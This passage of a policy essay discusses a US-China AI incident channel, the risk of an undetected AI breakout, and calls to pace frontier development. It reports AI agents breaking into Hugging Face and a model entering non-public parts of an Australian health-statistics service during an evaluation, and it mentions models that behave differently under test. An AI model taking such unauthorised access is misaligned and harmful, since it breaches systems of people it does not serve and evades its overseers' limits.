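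R Street, an American think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, reaches the same conclusion in *AI Dialogue with China* without the arithmetic. It supports talks and crisis channels because they would not constrain American AI development, but opposes enforceable limits because rivals could use them to catch up. It worries that the talks and channels will lead to such limits, as it believes happened with the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

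The naval treaty is a poor example of harmless talks drawing a country into limits, because Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap American ships. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't limit their missiles until nine years later, when Washington wanted a limit because the Soviet Union was building faster. A leader determined to keep racing can probably agree to an alert channel without having to accept limits.

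### What the follower learns

The channel gives China some protection against accidents but very little against a breakout, because a breakout that goes well is not an incident. If an American company's AI began designing its own successors, and each one was much better than the last and behaved as intended, nothing in either government's public statements would require the United States to tell China.

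A breakout might cause incidents, and an honest report of one would give Beijing evidence that a breakout was under way. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of a breakout at 10 per cent. Suppose it also thinks a serious incident in a given month is 30 per cent likely during a breakout and 10 per cent likely otherwise. If Washington reported every incident, an alert would raise Beijing's estimate to 25 per cent, and a month of silence would lower it to 8 per cent. If Washington instead stopped reporting during a breakout, a month of silence would leave the estimate at 11 per cent. A leader has the most to gain from staying silent when it is attempting a breakout, so Beijing would have to discount the silence.

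Two recent incidents show what an alert might reveal. Lim and Kok describe how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI has also said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Beijing would have learned something from an early report of either incident about how well American agents could work without people. Neither target was Chinese, so it is unclear whether Washington would have owed Beijing an alert.

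The channel could still be valuable to both countries for its stated purpose. If an American system attacked a Chinese network by accident, a prompt and believable explanation might prevent retaliation. Preventing retaliation requires minutes or hours of warning, whereas a follower facing a breakout needs months.

### What each government says it wants

The Trump administration wants to manage accidents without giving up its lead. In his November speech, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". After Shenzhen, he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve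 American leadership. By early November he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026).

Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, gives another reason for talking. She said that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going and helps it understand China's vulnerabilities, and even how to exploit them. Chow quotes her in an article about the benefits of the talks, but her remark also explains why Beijing might be careful about what it shares. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that a state would fear this kind of exploitation.

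Xi has talked more about safety than Trump has. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. One would expect this from a country that is behind and wants the leading one to be careful, but Beijing also has its own interest in avoiding limits. Lim and Kok report that it has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen, a consultant they interviewed, said China sees America's "zero sum" approach as the main problem.

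The same objection applies to both chip controls and verified limits, because either could keep China behind the United States. It applies much less to inspections that impose no limits, which Beijing has not addressed in its public statements about the channel. If China refused to admit inspectors, it would more likely be because of the fears about exposure that have blocked earlier agreements.

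Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's security centre, told Lim and Kok that he supports the channel because it doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. He wants designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures, details the governments had not published by mid-November.

The arrangement still does not cover chip controls, which the Commerce Department tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them. He also said that China's own chips were probably many years behind. An administration that believes China is that far behind will see less reason to bargain over the lead. The uranium estimates of the 1940s are a reason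 not to rely too heavily on that belief.

### Calls for something stronger

Some of the strongest pressure for a broader agreement comes from inside the American AI industry. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to put the subject on the agenda of their talks with China.

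Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that month, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require frontier laboratories to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

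The waiting period would use up part of the American lead. In Gan's simple model of a six-month lead, the gap between leader and follower would shrink by about 29 per cent if the leader stopped completely for 60 days, and by about 41 per cent if it stopped for 90 days. These figures are upper limits for a single wait, because companies could continue their research with older models. However, the loss could come close to these limits if AI were already doing most of the research.

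When Amodei announced the September slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). An American law would not slow those companies down, and the alert channel would not show Washington whether they were slowing down on their own. Neither country could rely on the other to pace its AI development without at least being able to observe it.

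David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic could well benefit from rules that smaller companies would struggle to meet, but that does not settle whether a wait between models would make AI safer. R Street's objection that rivals would catch up is more relevant to monitoring, because a reliable way to check on China could address it.

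Other sceptics think the two governments are not ready. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that, at a Brookings Institution event in October, Kyle Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and gradually adding to it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges, for example on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, could improve safety without binding either side.

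Godek and Elmgren also recommend a narrow scope in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They propose regular meetings modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when each side finds them useful. But even the maritime meetings have been fragile. China cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until April 2024.

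James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable model for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Incident reports would supply some of that data, but they would not include chip counts or the capabilities of unreleased models, which negotiators would need to agree on a limit.
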